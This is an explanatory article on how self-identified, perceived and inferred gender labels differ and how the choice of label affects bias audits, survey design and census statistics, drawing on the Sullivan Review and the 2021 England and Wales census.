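# Self-identified and externally assigned gender in research datasets: what the labels measure and what they do to bias audits

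## What a gender label is and who supplies it

A gender label is a dataset entry that records a person's gender. Researchers use these labels to describe who took part in a study, to train software, and to check whether a system treats women and men alike. A label may come from the person it describes, an observer, or a program, and labels for the same person do not always match.

Robin is a fictional woman with short hair. She ticks "woman" on a survey question about gender. Later, a worker sorting a collection of face photographs marks hers "man". Her name also appears in a list of scientific authors, where a program that guesses gender from first names labels her "unknown". Three datasets now hold three different entries for her, and it is hard to say that anybody was careless. The survey has her own answer, the worker recorded what he saw in the picture, and the program returned "unknown"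 because many men and many women are named Robin.

Self-identified gender is the gender a person reports when asked. A label from any other source is an external label. An external label is called assigned if another person supplies it, such as an interviewer or someone labeling photographs, and inferred if software supplies it. Which label a researcher should trust depends on what the researcher wants to know about the person.

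### Identity, perception and the birth record

*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a National Academies report by an expert panel for the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes sex from gender and treats both as having several parts. It defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitals, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. It defines gender as linking a person's identity, how they signal gender through clothes, hair and behaviour, and what a culture expects of people with particular sex traits.

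Three of the quantities that datasets record are gender identity, perceived gender and sex recorded at birth. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else. Perceived gender is the gender other people take the person to have. Sex recorded at birth is the male or female entry in official records. In Western countries, a medical professional usually determines it by looking at the newborn's external genitals. Intersex people have traits that do not all fit one sex, but in 2022 the standard US birth certificate still offered only male and female as entries for a newborn.

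A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and a cisgender person's matches it. Non-binary is an umbrella term for identities other than man or woman, and the panel included non-binary people in its definition of transgender. The panel also noticed that some people who fit this definition do not call themselves transgender, so it distinguished transgender experience, a difference between identity and birth record, from transgender identity, a person's own use of the term.

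No single kind of label covers gender identity, sex recorded at birth, transgender status and perceived gender. Only the person can report their gender identity. If the form asks, they can usually also report the sex recorded at birth and whether they are transgender. They are a less reliable source on their perceived gender, because they know how strangers tend to address them but not exactly how those strangers see them. A label assigned by an observer looking at a photograph is good evidence of perceived gender. It also matches gender identity for many people, so it is easy to forget that the people labeled were never asked. But an observer can't reliably tell from a photograph whether someone is transgender, cisgender or non-binary.

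What an inferred gender label measures depends on the examples the software learned from. A face classifier trained on the judgments of annotators, the people who label items in a dataset, predicts what annotators would say. A name tool based on birth registrations predicts what was registered at birth for a typical person with that name. Neither tool has learned how people identify, even if its output column is headed "gender". This is one reason why Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, tells practitioners to distinguish clearly between perceived and actual characteristics.

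### Three routes to a label

How often researchers use each method varies by field. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 with a gender variable that could be studied. The labels came from self-identification in 53 of these, from human annotators in 16 and from inference in 7, with a few papers using more than one method. The count of 53 may be slightly too high, because some of those papers used public datasets for which the reviewers assumed, but could not confirm, that users had declared their own gender.

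People are commonly asked their gender on a sign-up form or the background page of a questionnaire. The process isn't technical, and the hard part is choosing the wording and the answer options.

Some library data and official records also contain assigned gender labels. Pinney and colleagues point to a dataset in which library professionals recorded the gender of book authors, which other researchers then used to study whether book recommendations favour men. The National Academies panel explains that someone else fills in the sex on a birth or death certificate after a physical examination. On a death certificate, this is often a doctor or coroner who may never have met the person. The panel calls this proxy reporting, and the worry is that the proxy will not write what the person would have said. Evaluations of death records have found this kind of error for race, with more than 40% of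 American Indians and Alaska Natives misclassified. Gender can also be recorded without anyone asking about it, as on a marriage licence with one line for the "bride" and another for the "groom".

As an example of inferred gender, Pinney and colleagues cite a system that summarised tourist reviews on TripAdvisor and used a tool to guess each reviewer's gender from username and country. They also describe a product that Kentucky Fried Chicken and the Chinese company Baidu set up in 300 Beijing stores, which estimated a customer's gender, age and "beauty" from the face and then suggested a meal. According to Baidu, it would suggest a crispy chicken hamburger, wings and a coke to a man in his early twenties, and porridge and soybean milk to a woman in her fifties.

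Researchers can have good reasons to use external labels. Authors in a library catalogue may be dead, the people in a scraped photo collection may be impossible to trace, and in some studies there is nobody to ask. Bogen separates disparities that affect real people, such as women getting worse loan terms than men, from disparities in representations, such as an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men. The complaint about the image search concerns what the pictures appear to show, which is what an observer's label records.

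### What a bias audit does with the label

A bias audit is a test of whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups. It needs a label because it has to sort people into the groups before it can compare them. Suppose a company screens job applications with a program, and 200 women and 200 men apply:

| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Men | 200 | 120 | 60% |
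| Gap (men minus women) | | | 15 points |
| Ratio (women to men) | | | 0.75 |

The gap is the difference between the two rates, and the ratio is one rate divided by the other. The two measures can give different impressions of the same system. For example, pass rates of 80% and 95% have a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 0.84.

Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The screening program's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants get, for a ratio of 74%, which is also below the threshold. They observe that computer scientists who build fairness tools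 often cite the rule as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law, so it is used well beyond the hiring decisions it was written for.

The 0.8 rule's legal footing is less secure than it was. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US job-discrimination law, has put rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule on its regulatory agenda. The National Law Review stresses that the agenda states an intention and does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. Auditors can keep using 0.8 as a rule of thumb whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn.

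The table is accurate only if the gender labels are correct. Suppose that the company took its labels from photographs, and that seven of the 120 "men" who passed are women like Robin. With those seven labels corrected, the women's pass rate is 97 out of 207, or 46.9%, and the men's is 113 out of 193, or 58.5%. The ratio is now just above 0.80, so the rule no longer flags the program. Correcting seven labels out of 400 changed the result, though this took a particular pattern of errors, since all seven women had passed.

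Not all researchers who run audits ask people for their gender. Of the 20 papers in Pinney and colleagues' review that audited a system's behaviour, 12 used self-identified gender and three used inferred gender.

### Constructs, and two ways for a label to fail

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or political ideology, and have developed a vocabulary for doing so. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is the thing a measurement aims to capture, as distinct from the value recorded in the dataset. To measure a construct, somebody has to choose something observable to stand for it, and that choice carries assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the algorithmic fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and what was chosen to stand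 for it.

Their simplest example is height. Even here the measurer has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a wheelchair user standing height may be the wrong quantity altogether. After that, each reading is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here h is the true height, ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is the error in that reading. If the errors centre on zero, the average of many readings approaches h, but they may not. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct the average, and anyone who used them to compare men's and women's heights would overestimate the difference.

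Their healthcare example has a different problem. Some US health systems use a model to find the patients with the greatest care needs and offer them extra care, but many of these models predict care costs instead. Patients with the same needs but poorer access to care have lower costs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. Better cost data would not have helped much, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

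Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, including whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it agrees with established measures, and how acting on it affects people. They treat validity as a matter of degree that must be argued for in each case. Reliability is a separate property, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs. Later papers have used this scheme, including *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies it to language models that grade other systems' output.

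Gender labels can fail in both of the ways that height and healthcare illustrate, by measuring the wrong thing or by measuring the right thing with errors. If ten annotators saw Robin's photograph, all ten might write "man". That label would be very reliable, and it would be valid for a study of how strangers treat people, because strangers do take her for a man. It would be the wrong label for a study of women's careers, even if an eleventh annotator or a face classifier agreed with it. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Several of these scores use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so they tend to agree with one another, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they measure crime correctly.

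If an annotator accidentally clicks "woman" for a picture of a man whom everybody else sees as a man, the construct is sound but the entry is wrong. Such errors may be random, in which case they mostly add noise to a comparison, or systematic, like the heights on the dating sites, in which case they bias it in one direction.

Self-identified labels also have faults of both kinds. Jacobs and Wallach regard gender as an essentially contested construct, understood differently across cultures and over time, and say that measurements of it should ideally be self-reported. The dating-site heights were self-reported too, but a tape measure can show that a dater is wrong about height, and no comparable instrument exists for gender identity. The person's own account is as close to the construct as anyone will get, though whether identity is always the right construct to measure is a separate dispute.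 That account can still be recorded wrongly. Pinney and colleagues note that much self-identification data comes from forms with only two options, so a non-binary respondent has to leave the question blank or give an untrue answer.

If someone is asked their gender in two surveys and gives different answers, that would normally count against the measure's reliability. But Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the construct itself may have changed, as height does when people grow shorter with age. The National Academies panel describes gender identity as something that can vary over time and with context. A changed answer may therefore be a mistake or a correct record of a change, and researchers cannot tell which from the two answers alone.

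A form can also ask for the wrong thing or leave unclear what it is asking for. The panel found that most data collection uses a single question for both sex and gender. Some of these questions ask for sex, some ask for gender and some name neither. A cisgender respondent can answer without noticing the ambiguity. A transgender man answering a question labeled "M/F" has to guess whether the researcher wants his gender identity or the sex recorded at his birth, and two such men may reasonably guess differently. Both answers are honest self-reports, but the resulting data column mixes gender identity with sex recorded at birth.

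## Deciding what the label should record

Some questions about sex or gender are unclear because the researcher never decided what the answer should record. Scholars and officials disagree about what it should record. Some want the person's own account wherever they can get it. Others want to record how the person appears to other people, or the sex on the birth record, and some would prefer that many systems held no gender data. Few of them think one label suits every purpose, so much of the argument is about what the default should be.

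### The person's own answer

The case for self-identification starts from autonomy. Questions about identity concern a person's sense of self, so the National Academies panel wants people to answer for themselves whenever possible. If a proxy has to answer, the proxy should go by what they know about how the person identifies.

The National Academies panel also expects gender to explain more than bodily traits do about the social matters most population surveys cover, such as work, crime and political attitudes. It takes the same view of general surveys that include health questions, because their main use is to find disparities between groups and the social causes behind them. In these surveys, it would collect data on specific sex traits only when needed, for example to decide which follow-up questions to ask.

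Pinney and colleagues call self-identification the most ethical way to collect gender data, and say that people who supply their own labels are less likely to be misgendered later by a system that uses the data. They draw on critics of automatic gender recognition, software that guesses gender, often from a face. Os Keyes set out the dangers of this software in *The Misgendering Machines* (2018). Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and co-authors found that it performs worse on transgender and gender non-conforming people and cannot recognise non-binary people.

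*He, she, they* (Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), a paper on survey statistics, quotes Keyes's view that an error rate falling mostly on one population is a form of discrimination. Suppose a tool labels 10,000 people, 100 of them transgender, and gets 200 wrong, making it 98% accurate. If 60 of those errors fall on transgender people, the tool is wrong about 60% of them and about 1.4% of everybody else. Keyes's point is that this difference can't be seen in the overall accuracy.

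Researchers cannot always ask people their gender, as with dead authors or strangers in scraped photographs. Pinney and colleagues describe recommendations by a task group of the Program for Cooperative Cataloging on how to record an author's gender identity. If authors have not stated their gender, a cataloguer may infer it from clear indications close to the author, such as the pronouns in the author's own biography, but not from a name or a photograph. This keeps the label tied to what the person has said, but leaves some authors unlabelled. Authors who write about themselves in the third person may not be typical of all authors, so an audit that drops the unlabelled ones could introduce a new error.

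### What other people see, hear or read

A recruiter who rejects a CV because it has a woman's name at the top is reacting to the name, without asking how the applicant identifies. If the harm comes from a reaction like this, perceived gender is the label that explains it.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that how other people classify someone's race may affect that person's chances in life independently of how the person identifies. They cite work by Aliya Saperstein and co-authors, who compared several measures of race and argued that their relative importance probably depends on the outcome under study. Kennedy and colleagues think sex and gender raise similar problems but say that fewer studies have compared ways of measuring them, so the argument for gender rests partly on analogy with race.

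A name-swapping experiment isolates this kind of reaction. The experimenter puts a woman's name on one copy of a CV and a man's name on another, and an employer or a program judges both. The applicant does not exist and so has no self-identified gender. The experimenter controls what the name suggests and changes nothing else, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the name.

Here is how it might work with a language model. A tester collects 200 CVs and submits each one twice, asking the model whether to offer an interview. One copy carries the name Laura and the other the name Peter. These are invented results:

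| | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Interview under both names | 96 |
| Interview only as Peter | 24 |
| Interview only as Laura | 8 |
| Interview under neither name | 72 |

Peter gets 120 interviews and Laura gets 104, a gap of 8 points. The model changed its decision on 32 CVs, and some of those changes may be noise, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But noise should push about as many CVs towards Laura as towards Peter, so the evidence of bias is the 24 to 8 split in Peter's favour.

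A name can suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as gender, so a tester who compares an old-fashioned woman's name with a fashionable man's name may measure the effect of age rather than gender. Several pairs of names are better than one. "Robin" would not work, because readers would disagree about which gender it suggests.

The experiment also cannot detect gaps that names don't cause. Suppose a screening program ignores names but marks down anyone with a two-year break in employment. Swapping names would show no gap, but women would still pass less often if a larger share of women than men among the real applicants had taken such a break. Detecting that gap requires knowing the real applicants' gender.

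Critics worry about audits that use perceived gender for real people. Pinney and colleagues warn that an audit that infers gender may only guarantee that a system works for people who look or behave as their gender stereotypically should. If a system treats short-haired women badly, and annotators have labelled women like Robin as men, their bad results lower the men's average and the women's figures look fine. Defenders of perceived gender can reply that the auditor should label it as such and collect self-identified gender as well. The auditor can then check whether people whose gender strangers often misread get worse treatment. That mismatch may matter in its own right. Kennedy and colleagues make this case for race, where disputes over someone's classification can affect how strongly they identify with a group.

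### Sex recorded at birth

The UK government commissioned a review of sex and gender data in February 2024, led by Alice Sullivan of University College London. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, examined over 800 datasets, surveys and data policies and concluded that "sex" no longer had a stable meaning in them. The review's main recommendation is that public bodies should ask for biological sex by default, with the answers "Female" and "Male".

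Sullivan's reasons are that sex affects many parts of people's lives and that governments need data on it to measure disparities between women and men. Sullivan also argues that sex at birth means the same thing in every year and country, whereas legal sex depends on laws that change. In the UK, a transgender person can change their legal sex by obtaining a Gender Recognition Certificate.

Her statistical argument concerns questions that mix sex and gender identity in one list of answers, such as a data system used by Scottish rape crisis centres with the options "Male/Female/Intersex/Gender queer/Other". Most respondents to such a question in effect give their sex. If a model includes both this hybrid variable and a sex variable, the two columns are nearly identical and the model cannot reliably separate their effects, a problem called multicollinearity. If the columns agree for 9,950 people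 out of 10,000, any estimate of how their effects differ depends on the other 50.

Sullivan recommends recording both sex and transgender identity, in separate questions, and says that mixing them makes it impossible to follow what happens to transgender people as a group. Pinney and colleagues give a similar warning about merging categories. A dataset for testing whether search rankings are fair reduced more than 20 gender identities to "male", "female", "third" and "unknown", counting trans women as women and trans men as men. That made the data easier to use, but it may hide discrimination against trans women and trans men specifically.

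Sullivan rejects the phrase "sex assigned at birth" because she thinks a birth certificate records a bodily fact that already exists, and in very rare cases records it wrongly. In measurement terms, her construct is bodily sex, and the birth entry is a very accurate measure of it. The National Academies panel treats sex as a cluster of traits that do not always agree, so it would allow for more mismatch between the entry and the body.

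The strongest case for recording sex at birth is in medicine. Sullivan objects to the National Health Service giving people who transition a new patient number and a changed "gender" marker, because this removes information doctors may need. A system that reads only the marker might not invite a trans man for cervical screening he still needs. But sex at birth alone is not enough. Zwickl and Cheung (2026), in *Standardising Gender and Sex Data Collection in Clinical Care and Research*, point out that collecting only sex or only gender hides differences between cisgender and transgender people, and that hormone therapy may change a patient's risk of conditions whose rates differ by sex, including heart disease and some cancers. In *An expert perspective on diversity-oriented standards for assessing sex and gender*, a two-round survey, 17 specialists agreed that clinical studies should record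 both sex assigned at birth and gender identity, whatever the research question.

Researchers who don't ask about gender identity can't easily add it later. *Applicability of Existing Gender Scores for German Clinical Research Data* (2026), a review of 22 publications, covers methods that estimate a person's social gender role from things like education, housework and personality. Some of these methods work on old data, but none can recover gender identity. The reviewers found no validated standard score. In an Australian study of people over 75, most participants' gender scores on the best-known questionnaire changed at least once in three years.

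A second use for sex at birth is survey weighting. Pollsters give some respondents more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, and women have traditionally answered polls at a higher rate than men. The US census records sex in two categories, but many surveys now offer three gender categories. Kennedy and colleagues study this mismatch. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people has 590 women, 390 men and 20 non-binary people, and the census shows 510 females and 490 males per thousand. If the pollster counts the 20 non-binary people as female, each gets a weight of 510/610, or 0.84. If they are counted as male, each gets 490/410, or 1.20. The pollster could also drop them, but Kennedy and colleagues see that as a problem of both respect and accuracy.

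A question about sex would fill the gap, but imperfectly. The 2020 US census asked for "Person 1's sex" and let households decide what that meant, so some answers may reflect gender. Kennedy and colleagues don't recommend one method for all surveys.

Sullivan's critics object to more than the statistics. In the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), a press release on the first peer-reviewed response to the review, Jay Todd and Felicity Callard argue that compulsory recording of birth sex overrides participants' autonomy and researchers' academic freedom. They also say a strict binary misdescribes people with variations in sex characteristics, and that they found no sign that transgender people helped design or write the review. TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review* adds objections based on privacy and human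 rights law.

Callard's most telling criticism for dataset makers is that some recommendations encourage researchers to record sex by looking at the participant. A researcher who did that might enter Robin as male even if she is recorded as female on her birth certificate, so the "sex" column would contain perceived gender.

Part of Sullivan's answer on privacy is that researchers should explain why they are asking. She says a "prefer not to say" option may be appropriate, though perhaps not where missing data would be dangerous, as in medical records. Anthony Finkelstein, head of City St George's, University of London, supports her review and says that research will be "weaker and less reliable" without sex as a basic variable (*City v-c backs Sullivan Review on gender question in research*, Times Higher Education, 2026). That is a good argument for asking about sex, but it does not settle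 whether people should have to answer, and it does not support recording sex based on appearance.

The government has moved slowly on the review. In a written answer from March, the science minister Kanishka Narayan says that departments have received the review and are considering it (Parallel Parliament, *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, 2026). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Justice says it has reviewed the recommendations and is working to make its data more consistent.

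The House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* summarises an April 2025 ruling that "sex" in Britain's main anti-discrimination law means sex at birth. Government guidance followed in May 2026, and Meyer and Larter (2026), in *Gender pay gap reporting*, explain that employers must now base their pay gap reports on biological sex. These reports are a kind of bias audit in which the employer cannot choose the label. A company that has asked staff only for their gender identity therefore lacks the data it needs for the report.

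The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) covers 101 active UK surveys and confirms that they define sex inconsistently. In October 2026 the Service published a standard for sex questions with two targets, sex at birth and "certificated sex", which takes account of a Gender Recognition Certificate. Sullivan wanted sex at birth alone as the default. Its statisticians sped up the work to meet demand and have not yet tested the questions on some groups, including people with limited English and people from countries without comparable birth records. They hope to finish the main research for a gender identity standard in spring 2027.

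### Leaving gender out

Pinney and colleagues think researchers should first ask whether they need gender at all. They advise against using it to personalise search results or recommendations, a goal of 21 of the 73 papers they studied, and quote an older maxim that recommender systems should "box products, not people". Personalising by gender relies on stereotypes, and a system that already has data on someone's preferences has better information to use.

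Using the stereotype can also produce data that appears to confirm it. Suppose a film service shows romances to every new user it labels a woman. Some will click because romances are what the page offers, though they might have clicked on thrillers just as readily. The service's logs then seem to show that women like romances, and the next version of the system learns this from them.

Pinney and colleagues also advise against predicting gender, following Keyes and Scheuerman. Seven of the papers predicted it, some from written comments or from people's movements through a city. These predictions are likely to be wrong about transgender and gender non-conforming people, and making them means treating unrelated behaviour as a sign of gender.

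Even if a database omits gender, somebody can infer it later. One team in the review showed that websites can track a visitor's mouse movements and use them to predict age and gender, and then built a browser extension to disguise the movements. *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance* (León-Giraldo, Salamanca and Quevedo, 2026) describes how people can face surveillance, discrimination and exclusion from services when intimate data leaks or somebody links it with other databases, so having no record protects some people.

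Nobody can show a disparity without data on the groups involved. Pinney and colleagues give the example of an audit at Spotify, whose recommendations contained a slightly higher share of female artists than users' own choices did. Recommending more women was also associated with more listening to women later. Spotify could not have found either result without gender labels for the artists. León-Giraldo and colleagues report that, in the year from January 2025, about 360 US federal data collections stopped recording some of what they had asked about gender identity or sexual orientation. Officials processed 83% of these removals as "non-substantive" changes. Death certificates in Colombia have long omitted transgender identities, which León-Giraldo and colleagues say makes it harder to recognise violence against transgender people as a public problem.

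This objection works well against a complete ban, but hardly anyone in this literature proposes one. Pinney and colleagues consider audits a relatively good use of gender, because auditors look for harm and usually publish only totals. León-Giraldo and colleagues do not think every system should collect gender identity. They would ask whether there is a legitimate purpose, whether the communities concerned helped design the categories, and whether the data will lead to resources or accountability.

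An agency can also collect information without attaching it to the person in daily life. In 1949 the US standard birth certificate gained a line dividing the fields that appear on certified copies from those used only for statistics. Race moved below the line. The National Academies panel suggests that gender identity could go there too, so that researchers could study disparities without exposing individuals. How well this protects people depends on the rules about who may see those fields.

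When a group is very small, most of the people a survey records in it may be there by mistake. Sullivan puts people with differences of sex development, also called intersex people, at 0.018% of births under conventional definitions, though she notes that people dispute which conditions the term covers. In a survey of 100,000 people, that would be 18. If one in a thousand of the other respondents ticked the box by mistake, they would add about 100 false entries, and only about 15% of the people recorded in the group would belong to it. The Government Statistical Service gives this risk as a reason to begin with in-depth interviews.

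### Matching the label to the audit

These arguments can be applied to particular audits. The table covers five areas, with two questions about hiring because they need different labels.

| Audit question | Label that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: do women who apply get through less often than men? | Self-identified gender, unless the law specifies another category | The question is about real applicants and their results |
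| Hiring: does a woman's name lower a CV's score? | Perceived gender, as suggested by the name | The reader reacts to the name |
| Face analysis: does software that guesses gender get people wrong? | Self-identified gender, with transgender and non-binary people in the sample | Annotators who judge by appearance may repeat the software's mistakes |
| Speech recognition: does the system mishear women more than men? | Self-identified gender, plus measured traits of the voice | The gender label shows who is affected, and the voice may show why |
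| Clinical prediction: does a risk score miss illness more often in one group? | Sex recorded at birth and gender identity, plus relevant treatment such as hormones | Risk can depend on the body and on social circumstances |
| Generated images: does a request for "a doctor" produce mostly men? | Perceived gender | The person in the picture does not exist and has no identity to report |

The right label can depend on the audit question. If a face system unlocks phones instead of guessing gender, an auditor can still use self-identified gender to check whether more women than men get locked out. But if the failures happen because hair covers part of the face, the auditor would also need to record the hair to explain them.

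### Pitch and gender in speech recognition

Speech recognition shows this most clearly, because software can directly measure many traits of a voice, including pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Suppose a company tests its transcription system on 200 women and 200 men reading the same passage, and the system gets 12% of words wrong for every high-pitched voice and 6% for every low-pitched one.

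| | High-pitched voices | Low-pitched voices | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 | 40 | 10.8% |
| Men | 20 | 180 | 6.6% |

The audit finds a gap of 4.2 points between women and men. The gap is zero within each pitch group, so pitch accounts for all of it. Low-voiced women and men have the same 6% error rate, and the 20 high-voiced men do as badly as the high-voiced women. To reduce errors, the company should collect more high-pitched speech from speakers of any gender. Adding recordings of low-voiced women would improve the dataset's gender balance but do little to reduce errors.

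If annotators had listened to the recordings and labeled every high voice "woman" and every low voice "man", instead of asking the speakers their gender, the audit would show an error rate of 12% for 180 "women" and 6% for 220 "men". The gap would grow from 4.2 points to 6, although the system and the recordings are the same. The annotators would in effect have labeled pitch, and the audit would report it as gender. Any transgender women with low voices would be counted as men, and their good results would be counted as men's results.

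Real voices would not divide so neatly. If women still had more errors than men of similar pitch, the auditor would have to look at other features, such as resonance, speaking speed, accent or word choice. Several of these may be correlated, and a test on 400 people might not separate their effects.

The gap remains even when pitch explains it. In the example, the transcript is still wrong for 10.8% of women's words, and a company that published only the gap within pitch groups, which is zero, would hide that. Both figures are useful. The company can get the pitch figures from the recordings alone, without asking anyone their gender, but then it would not know that most of the people it serves badly are women.

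## Asking participants for their gender

A researcher who wants self-identified gender has to write a question that people understand and are willing to answer. Large surveys have been slow to do this. Wysmułek (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Sex in Surveys*, studied the documentation of 3,329 national surveys from 1966 to 2017 and found little opportunity for people to identify their own gender and a lack of non-binary options. The documentation was also often inadequate, so people using the data may not know whether an entry came from the respondent, a relative, an official document or the interviewer's judgement.

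### One question or two

The simplest design is a single question, "What is your gender?", with options such as woman, man and non-binary. It is quick to answer, doesn't require anyone to reveal the sex recorded at their birth, and lets an auditor compare women with men. It does not show who is transgender, because a transgender woman will normally tick "woman". Adding "transgender" to the list doesn't solve this, since she then has to choose between two true answers.

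The two-question method asks for the sex recorded at birth and then for current gender. Researchers count a person as transgender if the two answers differ, so the count includes people who never use that word about themselves. The method also avoids the ambiguity of a single "M/F" question, which doesn't specify sex or gender. A National Academies panel recommended it for US surveys. Canada's 2021 census asked about both, and so has the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, since 2018.

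The drawback is that every participant has to state their birth sex, which for a transgender person can mean revealing something that few people around them know. A study that will only compare women with men has no use for this information, so it has little reason to ask.

A well-worded question can still be stored under a misleading column name. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the General Social Survey stores replies to "What is your current gender?" under the name SEXNOW. Someone who uses the file without reading the questionnaire would probably think that column records sex.

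### Lists, free text and several answers

Fixed options are easy to count and show respondents what kind of answer the researcher wants, but they only suit people whose own term is listed. Free text lets everyone use their own words, and Kennedy and colleagues cite Cameron and Stinson, who recommend it for gender. Somebody then has to sort the answers, because one woman may write "F", another "lady" and a third "same as above", and survey weighting needs them all in one category. A researcher can sort 300 answers by hand, but a census office needs a coding system.

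Many surveys compromise by offering a short list and a space for another term. Australia did this in August 2026, when its census asked about gender identity for the first time. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (McGuirk, 2026) lists the options as man, woman, non-binary, a term the person writes in and "prefer not to answer".

Allowing several answers helps people for whom more than one option is true, but it makes the groups overlap. Suppose 1,000 people respond, and 520 tick "woman", 470 tick "man" and 20 tick "non-binary". The total is 1,010 because ten people ticked both "woman" and "non-binary". An auditor has to decide whether to count those ten with the women, with the non-binary people or in both groups, preferably before looking at the results, since the choice may change them.

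### Pronouns, refusals and asking again

Some forms ask for pronouns instead of gender. Pronouns are useful to anyone who has to write to the person, but they are a weak substitute for gender. A non-binary person may use "she", and a woman may be happy with "she" or "they". Some people leave the field blank because they dislike the question. The question also translates poorly, since Finnish and Turkish use the same word for "he" and "she". Library cataloguers rely on the pronouns in an author's biography because they often have nobody to ask, but a researcher with a questionnaire can ask for gender directly.

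A "prefer not to say" option gives people an alternative to inventing an answer or abandoning the form. It should be recorded separately from a blank, which may only mean that the person missed the question. Kennedy and colleagues warn that blanks are not random, because people who are neither men nor women may skip a two-option question in protest or because they don't know how to answer it. Statisticians often fill in blanks with estimates based on similar respondents. If non-binary people leave more blanks than others, this records some of them as women or men.

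Studies that follow people for years have to ask about gender more than once. The Poverty Tracker, a long-running survey of New Yorkers, added a non-binary option in 2020 after respondents requested one. Participants who joined before then could only answer "male" or "female", so some might have chosen the closest option available. Asking in every round corrects these answers and records changes in participants' gender.

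An auditor usually needs the gender answer that was current when the system made its decision, so the dataset should store the date of each answer. But a file with every dated answer also shows who has transitioned and when, so a project that doesn't need that history should keep only the latest answer.

### The 2021 census of England and Wales

A survey can also ask people whether their gender differs from the sex recorded at birth. The census of England and Wales did this in March 2021. The form had a question about sex, with the options female and male, and a later voluntary question for people aged 16 and over: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Respondents could tick "Yes", or tick "No" and write in their gender identity. The form did not define gender identity or give examples of what to write.

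According to *Gender identity, England and Wales*, the Office for National Statistics' first release of the results, 45.4 million people (93.5%) ticked "Yes", 262,000 (0.54%) ticked "No" and 2.9 million (6.0%) did not answer. The Office counted everyone who ticked "No" as transgender. It coded 48,000 of them as trans men, 48,000 as trans women, 30,000 as non-binary and 18,000 as having another identity. The remaining 118,000 gave no usable write-in answer.

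Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, argued that the figures were not believable because the question confused a substantial number of people into declaring a gender identity they did not have (University of Oxford, *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity*). He adds in *Counting transgender people in Britain* that the results contradict data on referrals to gender clinics.

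The most suspicious pattern involved language. Among people whose main language was English (or Welsh, in Wales), 0.4% were counted as transgender, compared with 1.6% of people with another main language. The second group made up 10% of the adult population but 29% of those counted as transgender. The highest local rates in the country were in Newham and Brent, two London boroughs with large ethnic minority populations.

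Someone could get the question wrong because it asks them to compare two abstract things, and because "Yes" is the answer for people with nothing unusual to report. A man with little English may recognise the word "gender", notice the box beside "No" and write "male" in it, and the census would then count him as transgender.

The Office for National Statistics (2023) replied that the patterns were consistent with misreading but did not prove it. It suggested that some groups might have higher rates because they are younger, and that transgender migrants might have chosen the UK for its laws and greater acceptance. The Office also compared the census, which gave 0.55% for England, with other sources. US studies gave between 0.3% and 0.6%, and a large survey of doctors' patients in England gave 0.65%. The patient survey gives only limited support to the census figure, because its question was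 very similar and the Office accepted that people might make the same mistake in both.

The Office for National Statistics also defended its preparation. It had translated the questionnaire into nearly 50 languages and held a rehearsal with over 100,000 households. In its tests, people had understood the final wording better than a plain question about whether they were transgender. Some people in the rehearsal said they found the question difficult, but fewer skipped it than the Office expected. That was weak evidence that people had understood the question, because those who misread a question usually answer it anyway.

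Scotland's census a year later provided a better comparison. Its form asked: "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" It defined "trans" and offered three examples beside the write-in box. The Office for National Statistics (2025) set the two countries' rates side by side:

| Main language and spoken English | Counted as transgender, England and Wales | Counted as transgender, Scotland |
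|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Another language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

Among people whose main language is English, the rates in Scotland and in England and Wales almost match. Among people with little English, the rate in England and Wales is 2.24%, nearly five times Scotland's 0.47%. If the true rate in that group were 0.47% in both places, about 18 mistaken ticks per 1,000 people would be enough to produce 2.24%. The populations differ, so the comparison is not exact, but migration and youth would have to affect the rates very differently in the two places to explain a difference this large.

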